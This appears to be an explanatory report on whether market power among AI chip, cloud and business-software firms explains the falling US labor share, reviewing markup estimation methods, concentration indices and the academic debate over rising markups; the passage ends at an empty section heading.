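# Market concentration in cloud, AI chips and business software: its effect on profits and wages

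## How market power links prices, profits and pay

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its prices above the competitive level, or its pay below it, without losing most of its customers or staff. In the AI industry, discussions of market power mainly concern a few American companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out well over half of the world's cloud computing, which is computing power that customers use over the internet instead of buying their own machines. Microsoft also sells the office software that much of the business world uses.

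These companies have prospered while American workers' share of the country's income has shrunk. Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total that people and firms earn from production in the United States. The country is on track for its first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

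Economists disagree about whether the success of a few firms explains workers' shrinking share of income. Some blame market power. Others think the firms' profits reward better products or reflect a temporary shortage of computing capacity. Still others point to automation, which can shift income from workers to the owners of machines even in highly competitive markets. These explanations could all be partly true.

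A business that rents cloud servers gains directly when they get cheaper. Consumers gain only if that business then lowers its own prices, its shareholders gain if it doesn't, and its workers gain if it hires more people or raises pay.

### Markups, margins and rents

A markup is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If a firm charges $100 for a product and the last unit cost $80 to make, its markup is 1.25. When many firms sell the same product, markups stay close to 1 because buyers can switch to a cheaper seller. But a markup above 1 isn't proof of excess profit. A chip designer may spend billions before selling its first chip, which it has to recover from the gap between price and marginal cost. An extra copy of a software product costs almost nothing to make, so at a markup of 1 its price would be almost nothing too.

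Outsiders can't see marginal cost, so they often use the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what the firm sold. If direct cost equaled marginal cost, a gross margin of 20% would correspond to a markup of 1.25, and a gross margin of 75% to a markup of 4. But the two costs often differ. A factory at full capacity can make one more chip for one buyer only by making one fewer for another, and the accounts don't include what the other buyer would have paid. Arguments about Nvidia's margin are partly about this difference between direct and marginal cost.

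In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. A seller earns a scarcity rent temporarily, while supply cannot meet demand, whether or not anyone is keeping rivals out. For example, a chip firm with more orders than it can fill can charge far more than its costs until new factories open. If the rent lasts long after they open, scarcity is no longer a good explanation for it.

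### From the markup to the wage

An employer can also have market power as a buyer of labor, which is called monopsony power. The usual measure is the elasticity of labor supply to the firm, written e, which is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows if it raises pay by 1%. When e is very high, even a small pay cut makes workers leave, so the employer has no power over them. The employer's power grows as e falls, because more workers stay after a pay cut.

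Suppose a firm employs 100 people, each of whom makes one unit an hour that sells for $100. Its customers are fairly sensitive to price, so it has to cut its price by only 0.2% to sell 1% more. One more worker makes one more unit, which brings in about $100, but to sell it the firm has to take 20 cents off the price of the other 100 units, which costs it $20. The worker's hourly output is therefore worth about $100 to customers but adds only about $80 to the firm's revenue.

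On the hiring side, let e be 4 and the current wage $64. To attract 1% more staff, the firm must raise everyone's pay by 0.25%, or 16 cents. The new worker therefore costs $64 plus $16 in raises for the other 100, or $80 in all. That equals the extra revenue, so the firm has no reason to hire anyone else, and the wage settles at $64.

The general formula follows from the same two steps. Write V for the value of the last worker's output at market prices, μ for the markup and w for the wage. A firm that maximizes profit expands until the revenue from one more unit equals its marginal cost, which is the price divided by μ. The last worker therefore adds V/μ to revenue. The same worker adds w × (1 + 1/e) to the wage bill, since 1/e is the percentage raise needed for each 1% of extra staff. Setting the two equal and solving for the wage gives:

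w = (1/μ) × (e/(1+e)) × V

With V at $100, μ at 1.25 and e at 4, the markup lowers pay from $100 to $80, and the factor e/(1+e), here four fifths, lowers it to $64. The markdown is the gap between the $80 the worker adds to revenue and the $64 the worker receives. If e were 1, the employer would keep half of the $80.

The formula describes pay across the economy, not at a single company. A dominant seller that recruits programmers in a city full of other employers can't pay them a fifth less because it is dominant. It pays the going wage but stops hiring sooner, when the last programmer's output is worth 1.25 times the wage. Pay across the economy falls toward $80 only if markups are common enough for the reduced hiring to lower the going wage. The formula also leaves out bargaining. Unions, or engineers whom a rival would readily hire, can win part of a firm's rent, so a very profitable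 employer may pay more than the formula implies.

One more step leads to the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Multiply the wage by the number of workers and divide by the value of output, and the result is:

labor share = (1/μ) × (e/(1+e)) × a

Here a is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labor. If a were 0.75, labor would get 75% of income under full competition, 60% with a markup of 1.25, and 48% with both that markup and a wage markdown at an e of 4. Technology determines a, and market power does not affect it. Automating part of a job can lower a, and therefore the labor share, without changing μ or e, so a falling labor share does not by itself show that market power has grown.

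### Three ways a dominant seller could affect workers

Higher prices reduce what workers can buy with their pay. For chips and cloud services this effect is indirect, because businesses are the main buyers. How much consumer prices rise depends first on the input's share of those businesses' costs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the industry's supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) gives the standard rule that, for a small price rise, the percentage increase in a product's unit cost equals the percentage increase in the input's price times the input's share of cost. If office software makes up 2% of a firm's costs, a 20% rise in its price adds about 0.4% to unit cost. The effect on consumer prices also depends on pass-through, the share of a cost change that a business passes on in the prices it charges.

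Markups can also compound along a supply chain. Suppose three firms in a row each charge 1.25 times their marginal cost, and the second and third firms' only marginal cost is what they buy from the firm before. The final price is then almost double the first firm's marginal cost. Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that such a chain of monopolies produces less and charges more than a single firm owning every stage would. Economists call this double marginalization.

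Market power can also reduce employment. A firm keeps its price up by selling less than it would under competition, and a firm that makes less needs fewer workers. Its customers may cut jobs as well. A company that finds AI computing too expensive might drop a product and the jobs involved in building it. But it could also keep workers whom cheaper AI would have replaced, so the overall effect on customers' employment is unclear.

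Adding the harm from high prices to the harm from lost jobs counts the same harm twice. If every firm has a markup of 1.25, one can describe the outcome as wages a fifth lower at unchanged prices, or as prices a quarter higher at unchanged wages. Either way, a worker's purchasing power falls by a fifth.

An employer's own power to set low pay also matters. This power comes from e, and a firm can have it without having power over customers. A mine in a remote town may sell its ore at the world price and still be the only large employer in the area, while a software company with a near-monopoly may compete hard for every engineer it hires. Reducing a firm's power in its product market would lower μ but might not change e, so evidence of high prices can't replace evidence about pay.

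### The AI supply chain and its most concentrated layers

AI products come from a long chain of suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and ASML near the start. Cloud providers sit between the hardware and model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Further along the chain, companies build applications on those models, and businesses and consumers at the end use them.

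The usual yardstick for concentration, how far a few firms account for a market's sales, is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. One firm with everything gives 10,000, and four equal firms give 2,500. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu applied the index along the AI chain, using market figures mostly from 2025:

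| Layer | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI | Nvidia | 86% | not available |
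| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| AI models, by usage | about a dozen providers | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |

The index figure for accelerators is missing, but it must be at least 7,396, because a single firm's 86% share contributes that much. Akimitsu's figures are generally conservative because they leave out the squared shares of small firms that the underlying data lump together.

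The figure for models is the least reliable in the table because it comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models, and excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Still, other evidence also suggests a contested market. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the model business highly oligopolistic, but it also reports that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, and that a model typically stays among the best available for its price for only a few months.

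Akimitsu's index does not cover applications, the layer that includes office software. There the OECD worries about lock-in, where a customer depends on a supplier because switching is costly, and bundling, where a company sells products together or more cheaply together than apart. Both can protect a seller from competition, whatever its market share. A company that has built all its systems on one cloud may have only one realistic supplier next year, even though the HHI for cloud is below the agencies' threshold.

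An HHI computed for a single layer also does not show when a firm operates in several. Google designs its own accelerators, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. The OECD notes that such companies can favor their own products at the next layer down, even while model prices are falling.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Cen and colleagues report an HHI of 0.054 for AI computing and hardware, or 540 on the scale used above, where a monopoly scores 10,000. The number is low because the index uses each firm's share of business relationships. The researchers collected more than 13,000 public documents about 36 model developers and had a language model extract every business relationship it found. The result therefore doesn't show that the hardware business is unconcentrated, as an ordinary HHI of 540 would.

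In such a count, a chip order worth billions of dollars can carry the same weight as a small pilot project. The 740 organizations in the hardware group include buyers as well as sellers, which lowers every seller's share. Cen and colleagues say that revenue shares would probably give a higher figure. For accelerators alone, Nvidia's 86% share gives at least 0.74 on their scale, almost fourteen times their figure, though that is a narrower market than theirs. By another measure, their own data look much more concentrated, with the best-connected tenth of organizations holding 85.5% of the ties.

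Market shares depend on how the market is defined. The OECD cites 2023 figures of 74% for the three largest cloud providers and 90% for Nvidia in graphics processors, the type of chip it sells as accelerators. Akimitsu gives 63% and 86% for 2025. These figures come from different sources, which may use different market definitions, so the lower shares for 2025 are only weak evidence that competition has grown.

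Even a correct HHI does not measure market power, and Akimitsu reviews the warnings against treating it as if it did. The economist Carl Shapiro has argued that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, as they should under competition. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally. Markups measure market power more directly, but estimates of them rest on strong assumptions about accounting data. One such estimate, by Jan De Loecker and colleagues, is that the average markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%.

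Akimitsu replies that these doubts mostly concern broad industries, while each layer of the AI chain is a single step for which users have few substitutes. This argument is convincing for ASML's machines, which nobody else makes. It is less convincing for accelerators, which large buyers such as Google can design themselves, and for models, where the leader keeps changing.

### How large the labor share and the profit share are now

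Several official series are called the labor share, and they differ enough to cause confusion. The 49.6% at the start of this section is employee compensation divided by gross domestic income. Compensation here includes government employees' pay but not self-employment earnings. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose over time. If companies in an AI boom fill data centers with chips that lose their value in a few years, depreciation grows, and labor's share of gross income can fall even if profits don't rise.

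The other common series comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product, and excludes government, nonprofits and households. It includes the self-employed, on the assumption that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. This figure is not labor's share of GDP or of national income, although news reports often describe it as one or the other.

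Both series have fallen a long way. The Bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that it had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*). The drop from 51.4% to 49.6% in a single year is large, if the earlier figure has not since been revised. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth about $330 billion a year.

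Workers' pay need not fall when their share of income does, because total income has been growing. But in the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in nonfarm businesses fell 0.1% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Profit figures need even more care. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, put profit margins at a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives third-quarter corporate earnings of $4.42 trillion, up 23% in a year.

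The two figures probably differ because they measure profits differently, not because profits collapsed between the two quarters. Crosby reports that official corporate profits grew by $400.9 billion, or 9%, in the second quarter, which implies a total of roughly $4.9 trillion, or about 15% of GDP. Daco's number therefore appears to be the government's broadest measure, which covers pre-tax profits, including those American companies earn abroad. The 13.37% is presumably a narrower measure.

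Corporate profits gained only part of the income share that labor lost. According to figures cited by Axios, labor's share of gross domestic income fell by 6.6 percentage points between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, while the share of corporate profits rose by 4.5 points, from 7.2% to 11.7%. The remaining 2.1 points went to other kinds of income, including depreciation, interest, rents, taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed.

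Recent price data are consistent with rising markups. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau's index of business-sector prices rose 4.7%. Labor cost per unit of output rose only 1.4%, while all other payments per unit, including profits, rose 8.8%. But Roytburg also describes oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer, so some of the increase may be a windfall for energy producers, unrelated to technology firms.

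Profits have also grown relative to the capital behind them. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* reports that Michael Feroli of JPMorgan found that the return on capital outside the financial sector has run above its historical norm since the pandemic. Companies could earn more by owning more machines without earning a higher return on each dollar of capital. Market power would raise that return, but so would scarce capacity or better products.

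These national figures leave out the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Their earnings from production at home count in those countries' income, so the rents in those earnings are not part of the American profit share. Rents earned by Nvidia, the cloud companies and Microsoft could appear there.

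## The view that dominant firms raise prices and hold down pay

Economists who blame market power for labor's shrinking share of income think it harms workers well beyond the dominant firms' own staff. If enough large firms limit output and hiring, even a small business with no market power can hire at a lower wage.

Supporters of this view argue that weaker competition would explain several trends at once. De Loecker and Goldberg report in *The state of competition* that profit margins, concentration and share prices have risen, while fewer firms enter or leave markets, workers change jobs less often and labor's share of income has fallen. Akimitsu cites a finding by Gustavo Grullon and colleagues that more than three quarters of American industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s, with higher margins and no matching gain in efficiency.

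In this account, new technology is a cause of market power. In the lecture *Dominant Firms in the Digital Age*, Eeckhout (2026) put the cost of market power at 8% of GDP and compared today's digital companies with the electricity, telegraph and railway companies of 1900. Governments now regulate those industries as utilities, but according to Eeckhout it took two wars and the Great Depression to undo their power. Part of the difficulty is that firms spend profits on lobbying, which brings regulation that protects those profits.

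### How to estimate a markup from a firm's accounts

Much of this case rests on an estimate that the average American markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) published it in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. They had to infer marginal cost because accounts don't record it.

Economists who study a single industry usually infer markups by estimating how strongly demand responds to price and assuming a particular form of competition between the firms. That takes price and quantity data for every product, which nobody has for the whole economy. De Loecker and colleagues instead used a method that Robert Hall developed for industry data in the 1980s. It assumes that firms make their output as cheaply as they can and can freely adjust at least one input within the year, at a price they can't influence.

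Take a firm with revenue of $100 million that spends $60 million on materials and production workers. Suppose that 1% more of these inputs would give it 0.9% more output. The extra inputs would cost $0.6 million, and the extra output would be worth $0.9 million at the current price. The price is therefore 1.5 times marginal cost. In general:

μ = θ × (revenue ÷ spending on the variable input)

Here θ is the output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input. In the example it is 0.9.

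Company accounts show revenue and spending but not θ, so De Loecker and colleagues estimated it statistically, by comparing how output varies with inputs across firms in the same sector. Productive firms tend to buy more inputs, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used each firm's investment as a sign of how productive it was. They let θ differ between sectors and change over time, but the sectors are broad enough that steel mills and car plants share one value.

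The data cover publicly traded American companies from 1955 to 2016. Such companies are few but employed 29% of private-sector workers in 2000. For the variable input, De Loecker and colleagues used cost of goods sold, the accounting line for spending tied directly to production. It leaves out selling, general and administrative expenses, such as advertising, management salaries and office costs. The choices of companies and accounting line both later became controversial.

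### A rise confined to the top

The average markup rose between 1980 and 2016 because the highest markups rose and the firms that charged them gained market share. De Loecker and colleagues ranked firms by markup, weighted them by sales, and found that the median stayed flat while the markup at the 90th percentile went from 1.5 to 2.5. About two thirds of the rise in the average came from sales moving toward firms with high markups. The rest came from firms raising their markups and from new firms replacing old ones.

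Most of the increase happened within industries of all kinds, although De Loecker and colleagues had expected technology to stand out.

Overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, which explains only part of the rise in markups, because profits grew too. After subtracting overhead and the cost of capital, De Loecker and colleagues found that the average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to about 8% in 2016. The stock market value of these firms rose from less than half of their annual sales to more than one and a half times those sales. Some of the recent profit may be a return on start-up costs that firms paid before they appear in the data, but those costs would have to have grown from 1% to 8% of later sales to explain the whole rise.

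The economist Susanto Basu objected that a markup of 1.61 is too high for such modest profits. If every firm were identical and had no fixed costs, that markup would leave 38% of sales as profit. De Loecker and colleagues replied that fixed costs reduce the implied profit share to 20%. Calculating it firm by firm, instead of for one average firm, reduces it to 5%, which is fairly close to the 8% they observed.

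Prices can fall even when markups rise. In *Rising Markups, Rising Prices?*, Conlon, Miller and colleagues start from the rule that the percentage change in price is roughly the percentage change in the markup plus the percentage change in marginal cost. If the markup rises from 1.21 to 1.61 times marginal cost and marginal cost stays the same, the price rises by a third. If marginal cost halves, the price falls by a third, rather than by half as it would with a constant markup. Customers of a dominant technology firm can therefore see prices fall every year and still pay more than they would under competition.

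### From markups to the labor share

The previous section's formula predicts that a higher markup lowers labor's share of a firm's revenue if technology and the firm's power over its workers stay the same. De Loecker and colleagues tested this on the firms that report their wage bills. A firm with a 10% higher markup had a labor share 2% to 2.4% lower, while the formula alone predicts a drop of about 9%. Poor data could explain some of the gap, since fewer than a tenth of the yearly company records include a wage bill. Firms with high markups may also use labor differently, or share some of their profits with staff.

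The effect on the whole economy is harder to test, because higher markups at some firms lower wages at others. In *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021) built a model of these effects and fitted it to American data from 1980 to 2016. The model matched the data only when it included both technological change and a change in market structure. In the model, wages fell and welfare was 9% lower in 2016 than in 1980, even though sales had moved to more productive firms.

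Simcha Barkai reached a similar conclusion in 2020 without estimating any firm's markup. Barkai used national accounts to divide income into pay, the cost of capital and pure profit. The cost of capital is the value of buildings, equipment and other capital multiplied by the yearly return that owners need to cover depreciation and satisfy investors. Pure profit is the income left after subtracting pay and the cost of capital.

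Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $65. It has $250 of capital with a required return of 10%, so capital costs $25 and pure profit is $10. The table shows two ways in which labor's income could fall to $60:

| | Labor | Cost of capital | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $65 | $25 | $10 |
| Machines replace workers | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| Markups rise | $60 | $23 | $17 |

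When machines replace workers, the income labor loses goes to pay for more capital. When markups rise, firms hold back production and need less of both labor and capital, so both shares fall. Akimitsu summarizes Barkai as finding the second pattern, in which the labor and capital shares fell together while pure profits rose. Among listed firms, De Loecker and colleagues also found that the cost of capital fell from around 12% of sales in 1980 to between 8% and 10% by the end of their data.

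Barkai's result counts against the simplest version of the automation story, in which the income workers lose goes to pay for machines. But it depends on a required return on capital that nobody can observe. If the assumed return is too low, the estimate understates the cost of capital and overstates pure profit. Leaving out capital that is missing from the accounts, such as brands and internal know-how, has the same effect. Pure profit also includes scarcity rents and the rewards of a better product. And if only a few firms own the technology that replaces workers, automation can produce pure profit too.

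### Power over customers and power over workers

Neither Barkai's method nor the markup estimates separate the damage to pay caused by firms' power over customers from the damage caused by their power as employers. Shubhdeep Deb, Jan Eeckhout, Aseem Patel and Lawrence Warren built a model to separate the two. Replying to comments on their lecture about market power and wage inequality, Deb, Eeckhout and colleagues (2024) say the model's main feature is that it combines both kinds of power in a single model of the whole economy. In such a model, a few firms compete with each other for both customers and workers.

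In *What Drives Wage Stagnation: Monopsony or Monopoly?* (2022), the same four economists applied this approach to Census Bureau data on American workplaces from 1997 to 2016. Power over customers grew during those years, while power over workers was roughly stable. They attributed 75% of wage stagnation in 2016 to power over customers and 25% to power over workers. If that is right, competition policy aimed at product markets could raise pay more than policy aimed at employers, even for people who have never worked at a dominant firm.

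The split depends on the model's assumptions about which firms compete for the same customers and workers. Some other models give the opposite result, in which markups are stable and firms' power over workers grows.

### Why AI could strengthen the pattern

The AI industry's costs favor large firms. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) write that developers spend enormous sums to train a model and then relatively little to run it. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. Spending on computing for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years.

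These costs create economies of scale, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. If a model costs $1 billion to train and answers a billion requests, each request has to bring in a dollar above its running cost to cover the training. A rival with ten times as many requests needs only ten cents from each. The same model can also check computer code, edit text and plan a holiday, which creates economies of scope. A company that already has a general model can enter a new line of business without paying for the basic training again.

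Korinek and Vipra worry that such a market could tip, meaning that one firm's lead becomes so large that rivals can't catch up. Intense competition could even lead to this. They report that in late 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Those prices don't cover the cost of training, so developers depend on investors or a profitable parent company to pay for the next model. If some of them run out of money, the survivors could raise prices.

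Their other concern is vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of the supply chain. Large technology companies control much of the data people create online, including emails, searches and videos. They also have the computing power that attracts the best researchers. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, and both Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Microsoft also hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. A company that owns both a scarce input and a product made from it may have a reason to deny rivals the input, a practice economists call foreclosure.

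The stakes for workers depend on how much AI can do. At present, a markup on AI models slightly raises costs for businesses that use them. Korinek and Vipra also consider a future system that can perform any mental task a person can. The market for models would then be the entire economy, and a markup on them would affect the price of almost everything.

But the market for models has so far become more competitive. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months. One of the top three developers, xAI, was less than two years old. The OECD's figures in the previous section show that prices were still falling in 2026. Korinek and Vipra have identified a real tendency toward concentration,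 but the strongest evidence of actual dominance is in chips, where they cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics processors.

### Which costs count as variable

The method for estimating markups attributes to market power whatever the estimate of technology (θ) misses. This is why Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) call the markup a residual in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*. If θ is wrong, or if a cost appears on the wrong line of the accounts, the whole error ends up in the markup.

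The estimated markup depends heavily on which accounting lines the researcher counts as variable costs. Suppose the firm in the earlier example also spends $20 million on overhead. Its markup, based on production costs of $60 million, is 1.5. The firm then moves $10 million of spending from production to marketing. Its sales, total costs and profits don't change, but a researcher who still assumes a θ of 0.9 gets a markup of 0.9 × 100 ÷ 50, or 1.8. If the researcher had counted all $80 million of operating costs as variable, the estimate would not have changed.

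American companies did shift their spending in this direction, so the choice has a large effect on the trend. Fernald and colleagues collected studies that changed one assumption while using the same data:

| Study and data | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| James Traina, listed US firms, 1950–2016 | Production costs only: 1.19 to 1.45 | All operating costs: 1.15 to 1.17 |
| Devesh Raval, US manufacturing, 1970–2010 | Labor as the variable input: up 90% | Materials as the variable input: down 50% |
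| Lucia Foster and colleagues, US manufacturing, 1977–2012 | Technology estimated for broad industries: 1.3 to 1.6 | Technology estimated for narrow industries: 1.0 to 0.99 |
| Mert Demirer, US manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Technology improves all inputs equally: 1.30 to 1.50 | Technology can improve labor separately: 1.25 to 1.30 |

Raval's finding that labor and materials give different markups is the most troubling. If firms can adjust both inputs equally freely, the markups should match, because a firm has only one price and one marginal cost. They may differ because firms have power over workers' pay, which makes labor look too productive for its cost, or because automation has lowered the true θ for labor while the estimate has hardly moved. The first explanation would support the market-power view and the second would undermine it, but distinguishing between them requires more information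 than the method provides.

De Loecker and colleagues respond that much overhead doesn't vary with output, so a measure that includes it is closer to a profit rate than to a markup. When they treated overhead as a separate input, the markup still rose by about 30 points after 1980, compared with 40 in their main estimate. When they combined overhead with production costs, as Traina did, their measure rose from 1.08 to 1.18 between 1980 and 2016. Traina's flatter result may partly reflect the starting date, since markups fell between the 1960s and 1980.

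These answers make it hard to dismiss the whole rise as an accounting effect, but on the combined measure the increase is only a quarter as large as the one that made the study famous.

### Revenue in place of quantities

Another objection is that accounts record sales in dollars, while θ is about physical output. A firm with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so its revenue grows more slowly than its output.

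In the example, 1% more inputs raised output by 0.9% and cost $0.6 million. A firm that maximizes profit expands until the extra revenue equals the extra cost, so its revenue also rises by $0.6 million, or 0.6%. A researcher who sees only revenue would conclude that θ is 0.6. The estimated markup would then be 0.6 × 100 ÷ 60 = 1, which indicates no market power even though the firm charges 1.5 times its marginal cost.

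Steve Bond and colleagues made this argument in 2021. Real estimates don't all equal 1, because researchers estimate one θ for many different firms and the data are imperfect. But the argument makes the level of the estimates hard to interpret, so an average of 1.61 doesn't reliably mean that firms charge 61% above marginal cost.

The trend in markups is less vulnerable, because De Loecker and colleagues found a similar rise when they fixed θ at 0.85 for every firm and year. The increase therefore comes from sales growing relative to production costs, not from their estimates of θ. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation* (2026), Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti also conclude that financial statements can show trends in markups, although measuring the average level requires price data.

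In a recent survey, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout repeat that output elasticities (θ) have not risen. They have good evidence that a rise in θ did not inflate the markup, but critics such as Demirer and Foster are more concerned that the true θ for production costs has fallen, as firms rely more on software, design and marketing. Holding θ constant would then make a change in technology look like a rise in market power.

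### The firms missing from the original sample

The most damaging recent criticism comes from Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), who accept the original article's method but dispute its data. For their comment, also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, they reran the study with its original code. They found that the code dropped every record missing a figure for either capital or selling, general and administrative expenses. This removed 27% of the observations, and the article hadn't mentioned it.

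American accounting rules don't require companies to report those expenses separately, and large companies including Ford, Delta, UPS and Citigroup have not always done so. The markup formula doesn't use the figure, so there was no obvious reason to leave these companies out. They tended to have lower sales relative to production costs than the companies that were included, and the gap widened over time, so leaving them out exaggerated the rise in markups.

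With the missing records restored, the average markup still reached about the same level in 2016, but almost all the increase came from finance and insurance. The database counts the interest that financial firms earn as sales, but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as a production cost. This produces absurd estimates for some firms, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose estimated markup went from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Benkard and colleagues found that without finance and insurance, the average rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

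De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied in October 2025 that small drug companies had distorted the new results. Some of these companies report large costs and almost no sales, which can produce implausible values of θ for their whole sector. Benkard and colleagues then removed every drug company from the data and got nearly the same result. They say De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger had removed only the drug companies with low markups and kept those with extremely high ones.

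The critics have the stronger argument. An economy-wide rise in markups should not disappear when one small industry is removed, or depend on leaving out companies like Ford and UPS. Census data, which cover all manufacturers, not just listed ones, also fit the critics' results better. De Loecker and colleagues had used those data to support their estimate, but Benkard and colleagues show that the increase in markups in the census data is closer to the smaller increase in the full sample.

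### What survives

Both sides find that sales have moved toward firms with high markups, and that the highest markups have grown. In the full sample excluding finance, the highest markups grew about half as much as De Loecker and colleagues reported. The two sides disagree about how markups changed within firms. Benkard and colleagues find that the average firm's markup fell over time, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakening of competition.

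A shift of sales toward firms with high markups can reduce labor's share of income even if no firm raises its prices or cuts anyone's pay, because those firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on workers. This can happen whether they grew by offering better products, as the literature on "superstar firms" suggests, or by keeping rivals out.

How much of the fall in labor's share this explains depends on how one averages markups. Suppose two firms each have sales of $100, and one spends $80 on wages while the other spends $40. If neither has other costs and θ is 1, their markups are 1.25 and 2.5. The sales-weighted average is 1.875, which would imply a labor share of 53%, but workers get $120 out of $200, or 60%. Weighting by cost gives 1.67, which implies the correct share.

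The rise in the average markup from 1.21 to 1.61 is weighted by sales, so it overstates the effect on workers. Weighted by production costs, the markup in the original sample rose by only about 20 points, from roughly 1.15 to 1.35, and Benkard and colleagues traced about five of those points to a coding error. The remaining increase would still cut labor's share of sales by more than a tenth, about as much as the fall in the official labor share, from 62% to 56%, that De Loecker and colleagues set out to explain. But in the full sample, Benkard and colleagues found little or no increase in the cost-weighted markup. Whether the method explains almost all of the decline or almost none of it therefore depends on which companies are in the data.

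Baker and Scott Morton defend the finding of rising market power because many studies reached it by different methods, each with its own weaknesses. Barkai's result is the best example, since it comes from national accounts and doesn't depend on which listed companies report their overhead. But in *Rising Market Power*, a Network Law Review survey of studies that follow single industries over decades, Nathan Miller attributes most of the change to technology, so even a confirmed rise in markups would not establish its cause.

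All of these estimates also stop before the AI boom. De Loecker and colleagues' data end in 2016, and Barkai's article appeared in 2020. The estimates therefore can't show whether market power caused the recent drop in labor's share to below half of national income. Answering that question requires evidence from the markets for chips, cloud computing and software.

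## The view that the profits reward better products and scarce capacity

Both sides of the markup debate accept that sales have moved toward firms with high markups. Many economists think customers caused this by choosing firms with lower costs or better products. If so, the profits reward firms for serving customers well, and removing those profits would weaken the incentive to do so. Some of the AI industry's profits may also come from a shortage of capacity, in which case those profits should shrink as supply catches up.

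### Large because efficient

In the early 1970s, many economists took high profits in concentrated industries as a sign of collusion, since a few sellers can coordinate on a high price more easily than many can. Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, argued that concentration and profits can rise together without collusion. If nothing stops new firms from entering, a few firms can win most of an industry's sales only by doing something better than the rest. Essential Scholars (2023), an introductory series on economists, explains that this raises profits because lower costs widen a firm's margin and a superior product lets it charge more.

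Demsetz used the profits of small firms to test whether efficiency or collusion better explains high profits in concentrated industries. Suppose a product costs large firms $8 to make and small firms $10, and competition keeps the price at $10. Large firms earn $2 a unit and small firms earn nothing extra. If the large firms colluded to raise the price to $12, small firms would earn $2 a unit. Demsetz found that large firms were more profitable in concentrated industries than in others, but small firms were not. This fits the efficiency explanation better than collusion.

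The test is less useful for detecting the practices that worry regulators today. A company that locks in its customers or bundles its products raises its own profits while hurting smaller rivals, which would produce the same pattern Demsetz found.

In *The Gains and Losses From Industrial Concentration*, Peltzman (1977) tried to measure how concentration affects both prices and costs. He found that it raised prices somewhat but had a much larger effect on costs. He therefore doubted that any general legal rule against concentration would work, though this leaves room for action against particular firms.

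### How labor's share can fall when no firm's share does

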